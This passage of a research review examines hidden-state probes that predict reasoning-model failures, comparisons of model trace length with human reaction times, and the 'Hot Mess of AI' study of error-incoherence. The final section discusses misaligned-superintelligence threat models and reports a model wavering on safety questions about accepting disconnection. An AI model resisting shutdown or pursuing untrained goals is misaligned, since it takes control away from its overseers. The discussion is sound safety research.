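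Stopping early on easy questions produced all of the saving and lowered accuracy slightly, to 78.44%. Weighting the votes then added 1.1 points, with gains in four of the five models. The size of the saving is weak evidence of the early signal's quality, because generating about 45 responses to every question would save roughly as much. Accuracy after voting also doesn't measure how well certainty ranks responses. For example, four responses with a certainty of 1 each that agree on a wrong answer will outvote one right response with a certainty of 2, even though certainty ranks the right one first.

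### Probes close to an answer

The best evidence that hidden states contain information about the attempt comes from the end of the trace. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, using factual questions with ten attempts at each. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen3-14B. Answer frequency is the share of a question's attempts that gave the same answer.

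| Questions | Probe, all attempts | Probe, same question | Answer frequency, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |

Across 1,019 mixed-outcome questions from the four sets, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 (interval 0.631 to 0.669). This is clearly above chance but well below the pooled figures, and about as good as answer frequency, which doesn't require access to hidden states. For a second model, Ministral-3-8B, answer frequency did better than the probe (0.669 against 0.637). Consistent with these results, picking the attempt with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote.

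Xi and colleagues used the probe to train models to state confidence that better matches how often they are right. Replacing each attempt's probe score with the average for its question made the Qwen model's stated confidence slightly more accurate on new kinds of questions. The differences between attempts at the same question seem to have been mostly noise for this purpose.

A reasoning trace often continues after reaching a tentative answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct. They report pooled AUROCs mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for one model on AIME. For a distilled Llama model on MATH, probe accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the text leading up to the answer, and 5 points lower 95% of the way through. Most of the late improvement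 came in the last tenth.

One trace can contain both right and wrong intermediate answers, so these probes could well detect more than difficulty. But Zhang and colleagues pooled the problems, and Bulut predicts that a within-problem test would shrink their results substantially. Stopping a model once the probe was confident saved 24% of tokens with no loss of accuracy, but a probe that only recognized easy problems could also save tokens by stopping early on those.

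### Early signs of haste in a looped model

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a within-problem signal much earlier in the trace. A looped model runs every token through the same layers several times, producing a hidden state on each pass. Kirin trained probes on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters and four passes, as it solved synthetic logic puzzles. The probes used the first 48 tokens of attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

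On the first set of puzzles, the AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Kirin then ran 1,164 new puzzles with a baseline that included facts about the question, such as the length of the proof. The AUROC was 0.681 for this baseline, 0.683 for the hidden states alone, and 0.734 for the two combined, but the interval for the improvement over the baseline included zero.

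The probe ranked the correct attempt above the incorrect one in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%). Both attempts in each pair were at the same puzzle, so difficulty can't explain the result. But a classifier using word counts from the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly, so on these puzzles the information was also in the visible text.

The probe seems to have detected haste. It was right for 76% of pairs in which the wrong attempt committed to an answer first, and for 52% of the other pairs. This resembles the two problems in Bulut's data where the model failed by answering too soon, and it suggests that rushed failures are easier to spot early than long, confused ones. But Kirin made the timing comparison after seeing the main result, and the signal hasn't clearly appeared elsewhere. The probe ranked 57% of pairs correctly for a related model on the same puzzles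 and 53% on grade-school mathematics problems, and both intervals include 50%.

### Locating the step that went wrong

An operator who knows that a trace is failing might also want to know where it went wrong, in order to go back to that point. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied this in two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted wrong traces from many points and recorded how often the continuations succeeded. The failures fell into three kinds. In a capability gap, the model hardly ever succeeds even from the beginning. In a near miss, it can still recover at every point tested. The remaining traces become unrecoverable partway through.

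A probe trained to predict correctness had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand to count a probe as using information from the hidden states only if it beat the best such baseline by 0.05, which this probe did not do.

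With the larger model, the probe rated 47% of the near misses and 81% of the traces that became unrecoverable partway as at least 50% likely to be right. The figure for capability gaps was within two points of 81%. A probe that only measured difficulty should have detected failures most easily on hopeless problems, so this one was probably responding to something else, at least among problems this hard. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, gave near misses the higher scores, so the ranking of failures depends on how the probe is trained and isn't a stable property of the model.

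Finding the step where a trace fails was harder still. The typical point of no return came 70–75% of the way through the trace, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the trace's length. With the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat it under one of two training settings. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, which may have hidden a real signal. For now, an operator who wants to stop a failing trace before that point would do about as well with the fixed fraction as with any single probe in the study.

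### What a probe paper must report

The comparison a paper needs depends on what it claims.

| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| The score identifies problems the model will fail | A baseline that uses only the question, ideally a probe applied before the first token |
| The score identifies attempts that will fail | AUROC among attempts at the same problem |
| The hidden states contain something the text does not | A classifier given the same question and the same part of the trace |
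| The outcome is predictable before the answer | A cutoff placed before the trace first states an answer |
| The score helps choose an answer | A majority vote over the same attempts |

The cutoff is easy to get wrong. Kirin cut each trace at the line marked as the final answer and called the result a prediction made before the answer. A later check found that 56% of the answers to one set of puzzles had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. Kirin also found that some earlier results were too high because related examples had ended up in both the training and the test data. All attempts at the same problem should therefore go in either the training data or the test data, not both.

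A paper should report the share of right–wrong pairs that came from the same problem and how it averaged the within-problem AUROC, along with the counts that any same-problem comparison needs. Weighting by pairs makes the decomposition exact but gives more weight to problems with an even mix of right and wrong attempts. For the logit gap, the within-problem AUROC was 0.583 when weighted by pairs and 0.615 when all problems were weighted equally.

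Most of these studies had too few mixed-outcome problems to detect a weak signal. The interval around the within-problem AUROC was about ±0.10 for Kirin's 43 puzzles and ±0.02 for the 1,019 questions from Xi and colleagues. These intervals suggest that distinguishing an AUROC of 0.55 from chance would take roughly 150 mixed-outcome problems with four to ten attempts at each.

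## Do reasoning models spend effort the way people do?

Across different problems, reasoning models tend to write most on the ones that take people longest. There is much less evidence about attempts at the same problem, but on visual puzzles it suggests that models differ from people. People who solve a puzzle have usually spent longer on it than people who fail, while models that solve it have usually written less than models that fail.

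### Reaction times and trace lengths

Psychologists often use reaction time, the time a person takes to answer, as a rough measure of how much thought a problem needs. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), compared people's reaction times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces. The study appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, that November. It covered seven tasks:

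- arithmetic with numerals, and the same kind of arithmetic in words;
- syllogisms, and a second logic task about whether statements are consistent;
- relational reasoning, such as working out an order from a few comparisons;
- intuitive reasoning about short everyday scenes;
- ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid.

According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most, for people and models alike. In posts about the study, de Varda (2025) reports that trace length and reaction time had an average correlation of 0.57 within a task, compared with 0.97 between the averages for the seven tasks and 0.92 across individual problems from all tasks.

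The within-task correlation of 0.57 compares different problems of the same kind, such as one syllogism with another or one sum with another, so all three correlations are between instances in the terms used here. The between-task correlation of 0.97 rests on only seven points, and the overall correlation of 0.92 mostly reflects the same differences between tasks. By Robinson's formula, with tasks as the groups, correlations of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 between them would give 0.92 overall if about 88% of the variation in both measures lay between tasks.

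A claim that models and people spend effort alike could mean at least four things, and each needs a different comparison.

| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Task claim: the same kinds of task are costly for both | Average effort on each task |
| Problem claim: within a task, the same problems are costly for both | Average effort on each problem |
| Outcome claim: effort goes with success in the same way | Right and wrong attempts at the same problem |
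| Process claim: both work through problems in similar ways | Experiments that change effort, or evidence about the computation itself |

The three correlations support the task claim and the problem claim. They can't test the outcome claim, because they don't compare successful with failed attempts. They are also weak evidence for the process claim, since two very different processes could both take longer on harder problems.

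### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. In the first, Dujmović used the analogy of a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. According to Hu and Wang's summary in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), de Varda and colleagues defended the correlation as a robust fact about how both systems divide effort among problems (the problem claim), but left open whether the two go through the same steps (the process claim).

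In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-120B on six of the seven tasks under five effort conditions, one of which removed the reasoning trace. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. On 12 addition problems, the model wrote about as many tokens for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit ones. They argue that if the alignment were real, changing the number of tokens should have changed accuracy. They suspect that models have learned from examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions, and simply reproduce that pattern.

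The experiment answers a different question from the one behind the original correlations, so the problem claim can still be true. A bookkeeper who checks every sum twice will spend more time on longer, harder sums, even if the checks almost never change an answer. In the same way, a model's traces could be longest on the problems people find hardest, even if the extra tokens do little for accuracy.

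The word "cost" is harder to defend. If a model answers just as well without a trace, it didn't need the trace's tokens to reach the answer. On arithmetic, at least, this is partly because the problems were too easy. The reasoning models in de Varda and colleagues' data solved all of them, so more effort couldn't have raised accuracy. But trace length still can't be read as a measure of necessary work, because little of the work on such easy problems was necessary.

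In their reply, de Varda and colleagues argued that traces are linked to accuracy and that trace length follows several dimensions of a problem's complexity. Some evidence also suggests that models do more than copy the lengths of their training examples. Hu and colleagues had compared reasoning models, the "teachers", with "students" that learned by imitating their traces. Hu and Wang report that the average correlation with human reaction times was 0.64 for the teachers and 0.34 for the students. If imitation were the source of the correlation, the students should have kept more of it. But the students may also have been weaker models, which could have lowered their correlation too.

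In the third letter, Yueqing Hu argued that a trace may be scaffolding, meaning that its tokens help the model generate later tokens but their number need not reflect how much work the problem took. Training could also reward features of long responses that are unrelated to solving the problem. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful to predict how long people take. They are right about prediction, since a token count can rise with difficulty even if the text misdescribes the model's computation. But their reply doesn't support the process claim, which needs evidence about the computation.

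### Effort settings that barely changed effort

Hu and Tianhong Wang then tested whether the correlation with human times depends on how hard a model is told to think. They ran gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B at low, medium and high effort on the six tasks other than ARC. Within tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, depending on the model and the task, and hardly changed with the effort setting. The correlation between task averages was 0.89 at all three settings.

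But the effort settings had little effect on trace length. On arithmetic, average length was about the same at high and low effort, and on the other tasks the differences were modest. Hu and Wang write in their methods section that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. They still conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit on tokens, and that training has already fixed how a model divides its effort among problems.

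That may be true, but a simpler reading is that the effort settings hardly changed anything in this experiment. They can matter on other questions. In the tests by Carlon and colleagues, gpt-oss models at high effort often kept writing after the same models at lower effort had finished. The statistical test was also inconclusive. It used 12 pairs of correlations, from two related models on the same six tasks, and the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did.

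Hu and Wang's arithmetic analysis is more informative about the problem claim. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, no carrying versus carrying, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. With two formats and two models, that makes 16 comparisons at each effort setting. The models used more tokens on the harder problems in all 16 comparisons at low and medium effort, and in 15 at high effort. Hu and Wang count this as 47 out of 48, but the three settings produced nearly the same traces, so the evidence is closer to one set of 16 comparisons than to 48 independent results.

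Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models write the same amount for every sum. The result for one-digit and two-digit numbers also qualifies what Vankov and colleagues found on their 12 problems. There seems to be a difference in the expected direction, though a small one.

Hu and Wang place more emphasis on carrying. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sums were written in numerals but not in words, and gpt-oss-120B likewise wrote significantly more when sums in numerals required carrying. A direct test of whether the effect of carrying differs between the two formats would be better evidence of a match, because one significant result and one nonsignificant result can come from effects of nearly the same size.

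### Choosing the best explanation

A model might also learn which problems look hard. Some forms of syllogism are harder than others, for example, and a model could write more whenever a problem has one of those forms. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tried to avoid this by using problems whose form gives no such clue. In abductive reasoning, the solver picks the explanation that best fits some facts. In one item, a man works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the worse one is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

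In the experiment, each of the 120 participants answered 40 of the 160 items. Reaction time correlated strongly with the amount of text to read (0.67), so Arthur adjusted both reaction time and trace length for item length. This adjustment matters in any such comparison because a longer problem takes people longer to read and gives a model more to restate.

After the adjustment, the correlation was 0.55 for gpt-oss-120B, 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.23 for Qwen3-32B. It was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training. These results support the problem claim. But the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically clear, so the study gives little reason to think that reasoning training produced the alignment.

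Arthur also ran three models many times on every item, with some randomness in token choice, and averaged the trace lengths. For gpt-oss-20B, the correlation rose from 0.41 with a single run and no randomness to 0.55 with the average of 25 runs. Arthur suggests that models become more like people when they can explore several lines of reasoning. But averaging would also raise the correlation by removing noise. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, so a reliability of about 0.56 for the length of a single trace would explain the whole increase. Comparing a single run with randomness to a single run without it would separate the two explanations.

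People and models also tended to fail the same items. Human accuracy was 82.5% on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. People and models likely agree about which problems take longest in part because they agree about which are hard, and they can agree about that even if they arrive at answers in different ways.

### Judgments with no correct answer

Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content*, set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from how long people took. Each of 1,854 American participants saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. In some pairs, the posts contained slurs that differed greatly in offensiveness, which made the choice easy. In others, both posts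 had the same slur or neither had any, so the choice depended on other things, such as the topic or the replies.

People took 31% longer over these matched pairs than over the rest. The models' traces were also longer, by 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B). Because Davidson drew the pairs at random, this is good evidence that similar offensiveness caused the extra effort in both groups. It also makes the training-data explanation less convincing, since the posts were all of similar length and had no correct answers to learn. Davidson acknowledges that models may have learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons.

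The analysis gives each participant an intercept, so it compares a person's slow decisions with the same person's fast ones. This removes the difference between careful participants and those who click through a survey. But it holds the person constant while the problem varies, which is the reverse of the fixed-effects model for problems, and nearly every pair had only one human judge. The study therefore supports the problem claim, with evidence from an experimental manipulation. It can't test the outcome claim, because no answer counts as right or wrong.

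The size of the correlation depended on how Davidson grouped the decisions. The ceiling in the table is the highest correlation any predictor could reach given the noise in the human averages.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Correlation, six models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single decisions) | 27,071 | 0.15 to 0.19 | – |
| By slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
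| By slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| By slurs | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

Random groups of the same sizes gave correlations of only 0.14 to 0.19, so averaging alone did not produce the high correlations. Trace length is a good guide to which kinds of decision take people longer, but Robinson's warning about group averages also applies. A moderation team could use trace length to decide which kinds of case deserve human review, but it would learn little about how long one person will take on one case.

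### Right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, by Han-yu Wang, is the study that takes on the outcome claim. It reanalyzes the data that de Varda and colleagues released, along with the records of individual human attempts behind three of the tasks. The main regression is

$$\log t = a_i + d_m + b\,y + h\,(y \times M) + e.$$

Here $t$ is the duration of an attempt, in seconds for people and in tokens for models. The variable $y$ is 1 if the attempt was right, and $M$ is 1 if a reasoning model made it. The terms $a_i$ and $d_m$ are intercepts for the problem and the agent. The coefficient $b$ measures how much longer people's right attempts last than their wrong ones, and $h$ measures how far the models' slope differs from the human one. Taking logarithms makes both slopes proportional changes, so seconds don't have to be converted into tokens.

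Wang's main test uses H-ARC, which has 400 ARC puzzles, 4,091 human attempts and 1,637 attempts by six models. A Mundlak model separates the slopes:

| Group | Same puzzle | Between puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.24 | −0.54 |
| Models | −0.23 | −1.21 |

On the same puzzle, people's right attempts lasted about 27% longer than their wrong ones, while models' right attempts were about 21% shorter than their wrong ones. Between puzzles, people and models both spend less effort on those they usually solve. A study that compared only between puzzles would find the two groups alike and miss the difference in how they fail.

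Pooling would also hide the human pattern. When Wang compared all of people's right and wrong attempts, ignoring which puzzle they came from, the difference in log duration was only a tenth of a standard deviation. Successes took longer than failures on each puzzle, but more of the successes came from easy puzzles, which took less time, so the two effects nearly canceled out.

In the main regression, which covers 5,728 attempts, the difference between the models' slope and the human slope was −0.66 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.50). On the 144 intuitive-reasoning problems, the difference was −0.41. The models' slope on those problems was −0.33, and the human slope was +0.10, which was not clearly different from zero.

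### A slope that changes sign

On the third task, relational reasoning, Wang analyzed the models alone and found that their right attempts were longer than their wrong ones, with a slope of +0.31. Puzzlingly, the models' slope was −0.50 in a regression that combined the same 348 model attempts with the human attempts.

The reason is that the joint regression gives people and models a shared intercept for each problem. Suppose people take equally long over two problems, and a model solves the first in 1,000 tokens and fails the second in 3,000. The model attempted each problem once, so its data can't be used to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. But the shared intercepts come mostly from people, who took equally long over both. The regression therefore attributes the model's extra 2,000 tokens to the failure, although the second problem may be harder for the model.

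On the relational task, people made more than 97% of the attempts in the joint regression, so the intercepts are determined almost entirely by human data. The next table compares the joint estimate with the difference between slopes from separate regressions, in which each group has its own intercepts.

| Task | People alone | Models alone | Difference | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.51 | −0.66 |
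| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.97 |

(The models' slope on visual puzzles is −0.27 here and −0.23 in the Mundlak model, probably because not every model has a usable attempt at every puzzle.)

The shared intercepts account for nearly all of the joint estimate on relational reasoning, but only perhaps a quarter of it on visual puzzles. The lengths of the models' reasoning traces vary more with difficulty than people's response times do, and human intercepts can't account for the extra variation. The separate regressions are therefore a better test of the outcome claim. Their results are evidence against that claim on visual puzzles and, with less certainty, on intuitive reasoning.

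On relational reasoning they show no clear difference, and the direction of the models' slope is uncertain because each model made only five to eight errors. DeepSeek-V3, the model without reasoning training, also wrote much more when it was wrong on these problems. So language models may commonly write more when they are wrong, whether or not they have been trained to reason at length.

Wang also repeated the joint regression with one model at a time. On visual puzzles, the difference ranged from −0.58 to −0.83 for the four models with the most data. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because each model made only one attempt at each puzzle, so its slope comes entirely from comparing different puzzles after adjusting for human times.

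### Different people and different models

The separate regressions still compare different models, because each model attempted each puzzle only once. Puzzles that are hard only for some models could therefore produce the negative slope.

The models also got only 247 of 1,637 attempts at the visual puzzles right, so the slope depends on the limited number of puzzles that one model solved and another did not. Missing data may also matter. The records for one Qwen model cover only 43 of the 400 puzzles, and 39 of those answers are right, so they are probably not typical of that model's attempts.

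The released human records don't identify the participants, and the slope compares different people. Suppose half the participants are careful, taking 120 seconds per puzzle and solving 70% of them, while the other half hurry, taking 40 seconds and solving 30%. Right attempts then last 96 seconds on average and wrong ones 64, even though nobody gave up on a puzzle that was going badly. An intercept for each person, as in Davidson's study, would remove this difference.

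Wang argues that people persist selectively, dropping some attempts early and continuing with others that look promising. Records of participants' on-screen actions give this some support. Among wrong attempts, the median number of grid edits was 16 in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. Adjusting for the number of edits cut the human slope from 0.24 to 0.125.

Part of that reduction may reflect time spent drawing rather than thinking. In an ARC puzzle, a person has to draw the answer as a grid, so someone who submits an unfinished grid is both quicker and wrong. Human time includes the drawing, whereas a model's token count covers only the trace before the answer. The intuitive-reasoning task should be less affected by drawing time, and its human slope is also less than half as large.

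The evidence is stronger for models than for people. Feng and colleagues, among others, sampled the same model repeatedly on the same question, and most of the models they tested did worse on their longer attempts. Those studies used mathematics and science questions, so they don't confirm the result on visual puzzles, but they make it more believable.

To explain the contrast, Wang turns to a theory in which a thinker continues as long as another step is worth its cost. The net value of one more step from state $s_t$ is

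$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\mid s_t\big] - \kappa,$$

where $V$ is the expected value of stopping and giving the best available answer, and $\kappa$ is the cost of a step. A person pays $\kappa$ in time and tedium and may quit when progress seems unlikely. A model will write long failures if its training has made $\kappa$ too small or has made further search look more promising than it is. The length division in GRPO, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, could have the first effect.

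This explanation goes well beyond the data, since the study did not measure what people or models expected from another step. Long failures could also result from a sensible policy, if persistence rescues enough attempts to justify the effort spent on those that still fail. Wang proposes randomizing token budgets to find out.

### When more time helps people

In people, too, the relationship between time spent and accuracy varies by task. In 2014, Goldhammer and colleagues analyzed a computer-based test of about a thousand people in Germany. People who spent longer on problem-solving tasks were more often right, especially on the harder ones, while people who spent longer on reading tasks were more often wrong, especially on the easier ones. The researchers suggested that reading is largely routine for skilled adults, so slowness is a sign of difficulty, whereas working deliberately helps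 with unfamiliar problems.

The human slopes on visual puzzles fit this account, at +0.32 on the hardest puzzles and +0.13 on the easiest quarter. The content of a problem can also matter. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* used the Wason task, in which a person chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. Participants who answered slowly did better than chance when the rule was realistic, but not when it was arbitrary.

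Deliberation can also make people worse at some tasks. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used such tasks to look for cases where written reasoning hurts models, and found some. They stress that the parallel between people and models is imperfect. Their result supports a separate version of the alignment claim, about which tasks thinking helps with at all. It comes from comparing performance with and without reasoning, not from measuring trace lengths.

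So the outcome claim needs a separate test for each task. A negative slope for models on mathematics would differ from the human pattern on hard problem-solving tasks but resemble the human pattern on routine reading. If some mathematics is routine for reasoning models, their long traces may indicate difficulty for the same reason that slow reading does.

A proper test would track which person gave each answer and have the same model attempt each problem several times. Arthur's experiment nearly has the data. About 30 people answered each item, each person answered 40 items, and two of the models have 25 runs per item. Arthur averaged those runs before comparing them with people, but the individual runs would show whether each model's longer attempts at an item were right more or less often. For the human attempts, a regression with intercepts for both person and item would show the same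 thing while accounting for differences between careful and hasty participants.

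## Does longer reasoning make a model's failures less consistent?

When a model attempts the same question many times, failures tend to be less consistent among its longer attempts than among its shorter ones. But larger reasoning budgets made failures slightly more consistent in most of the models tested, so the extra reasoning itself probably doesn't cause the inconsistency.

Most of the evidence comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), whose main finding is that the longer models reason, the more their errors come from randomness. The paper asks whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. The phrase comes from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), later a co-author of the paper, who pointed out that fears of misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent",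 although people are intelligent and often incoherent. Hägele and colleagues take their finding as evidence that future failures may look less like the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for and more like industrial accidents, as when an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model answers one multiple-choice question many times. Write the right answer as a list $y$ with a 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, write each attempt's answer $f$ in the same way, and let $\bar f$ be the average of the attempts. Then

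$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

If A is correct and the model picks A in four of ten attempts and B in the other six, $\bar f$ is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) and the squared bias is $0.6^2+0.6^2=0.72$. Each wrong attempt has an error of 2 and each correct attempt has an error of 0, so the average error is 1.2. The variance is the remaining 0.48, and the error-incoherence is $0.48/1.2=0.4$.

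This version uses the Brier score. Hägele and colleagues mainly report another version, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which has an odd effect when each attempt gives a single answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that error-incoherence is then approximately

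$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g},$$

where $p_g$ is the share of attempts that are right and $p_m$ is the share that give the model's most common answer. Whenever the most common answer is the right one, the result is about 1, however rarely the model makes a mistake.

| Answers in ten attempts (A is right) | Accuracy | Brier version | KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 9, B 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A 4, B 2, C 2, D 2 | 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
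| A 4, B 6 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| B 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows have the same accuracy but differ in how consistent the mistakes are, which is what the measure is meant to capture. The last two rows show a difficulty with the measure, since error-incoherence goes up even though the model has improved from always picking B to sometimes picking A.

On SWE-bench, models fix reported problems in real software, and each outcome is whether the model's code passes a unit test. If the code passes a test in a share $q$ of runs, the error is $1-q$, the squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so error-incoherence for that test is simply its pass rate, $q$. The measure counts two runs that fail the same test as consistent, even if they fail because of different bugs.

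### Sorting questions by average length

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each question. The tests included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They sorted the questions by average trace length, or by number of actions for SWE-bench, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer traces. On GPQA, error-incoherence and its rise with trace length were nearly the same for every size of Qwen3, although the larger models were more accurate.

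This is a between-instance comparison. Accuracy on the multiple-choice tests was lower in the groups with longer traces, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by length also sorts by difficulty.

Mistakes in the answer key could also produce such a trend. Hägele and colleagues assume there are none, but a model that gives the true answer to a mislabeled question every time will look consistently wrong. Suppose each group of 100 questions has three such mislabeled questions, and the model gets each of the other 97 right 95% of the time in an easy group and 80% of the time in a harder one. Under the KL version, errors on the 97 questions count as variance and errors on the three count as bias. Error-incoherence is then $4.85/7.85 = 0.62$ in the easy group and $19.4/22.4 = 0.87$ in the harder one. Without the mislabeled questions, it would be about 1 in both.

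The abstract reports the trend for all tasks and frontier models measured, but for the multiple-choice safety questions, the appendix leaves out the sets without noticeable trends and describes the rest as sometimes noisy. The paper's sample transcript is one of the most variable cases in the data. In it, Claude Sonnet 4 switches on almost every attempt between two answers about being disconnected.

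### Splitting the attempts at each question

The median split is better evidence because it holds the question fixed. For each GPQA question, Hägele and colleagues put the attempts with below-median length in one group and those with above-median length in another, then calculated error-incoherence for each group. On SWE-bench they split the runs at each task's median number of actions. On both benchmarks, error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, while accuracy was similar in the two halves. (The paper shows the sizes of these gaps only in graphs.)

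The median split keeps questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, and these shrink any difference in accuracy between longer and shorter attempts. The similar accuracy is therefore compatible with findings that longer attempts at the same question are less accurate, including Feng and colleagues' results on GPQA.

A fall in bias alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, although it can raise the measure, which is a ratio, even if variance stays the same. If total error is about the same in both halves, any fall in bias must come with a roughly equal rise in variance. This reasoning holds when each attempt gives a single answer, as Qwen3's did on GPQA. It is looser for the main GPQA results from Claude and OpenAI's models, which stated a probability for each option, because two sets of probabilities can give the same accuracy but different errors. It is also looser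 for SWE-bench, where two groups of runs can have similar scores but different errors, because a run's score depends on whether the code passes every test for the task, while the error counts each test separately.

But a rise in variance at constant accuracy isn't necessarily bad. Suppose that on short attempts, a model always gets one question right and always gives the same wrong answer to another. On long attempts, it gets the first right 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, with the same wrong answer to each otherwise. Accuracy is 50% for both short and long attempts, but the KL version of error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5. Half of the new variance comes from sometimes missing the first question, and the other half comes from sometimes getting the second one right.

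The split also selects attempts by something that happened during them, so the attempt-level confounding described earlier still applies. One critic of the paper suggests that a short chain of reasoning can plausibly justify fewer of a question's answers than a long one. For example, a familiar formula might lead straight to B in 2,000 tokens. In other attempts, the model might detect a problem with the formula, try other methods and end up at A, C or D after 6,000. The short half will then be consistent and the long half scattered because the model doubted the formula in the long attempts, not because it used more tokens.

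*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a case that may work this way. It studies how models' values influence their answers, using estimation questions with a threshold that has a "good" and a "bad" side. On eight of nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7 showed less bias when it reasoned longer. Models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side, and the paper suggests that this starting point led to both the longer reasoning and the lower bias. Another possible explanation is that thinking longer makes the model more objective. Anyone who split those attempts by length would find that the consistent part of the error was smaller in the long half, whether or not the extra reasoning had reduced it.

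Two details of the experiments may add to the gap. The 30 attempts at each GPQA question used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts per set. If some examples make a model both write more and answer less predictably, they will produce a gap unrelated to natural variation in length. Hägele and colleagues also stopped any SWE-bench run that reached 250 messages or an hour, and scored the software as unchanged. Runs that reached the message limit would normally be in the longer half, which would then contain both their failures and the successes of long runs that finished in time.

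### Changing the reasoning budget

Hägele and colleagues also assigned different reasoning budgets on GPQA, setting OpenAI's models to low, medium and high effort and giving Claude Sonnet 4 budgets from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The change in error-incoherence was much smaller than the gap between the short and long halves, and in the opposite direction.

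Gema and colleagues found the same reversal in some of their accuracy tests, where larger budgets helped a model whose own longer attempts were less accurate. Because of this reversal, the gap observed here can't be read as the effect of longer reasoning. If a larger budget lowers both total error and the share of that error due to variance, it must also lower the variance itself. The effect may depend on how an experimenter adds reasoning, though, since *Does Thinking More Always Help?* found that forcing models to continue reasoning made their answers more variable.

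Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help because models get better at backtracking and correcting errors. They found little direct support for this in Qwen3's traces. Questions whose traces used the word "Wait" more often had higher error-incoherence on MMLU, with no clear trend on GPQA. This again compares different questions, so it doesn't rule out the explanation.

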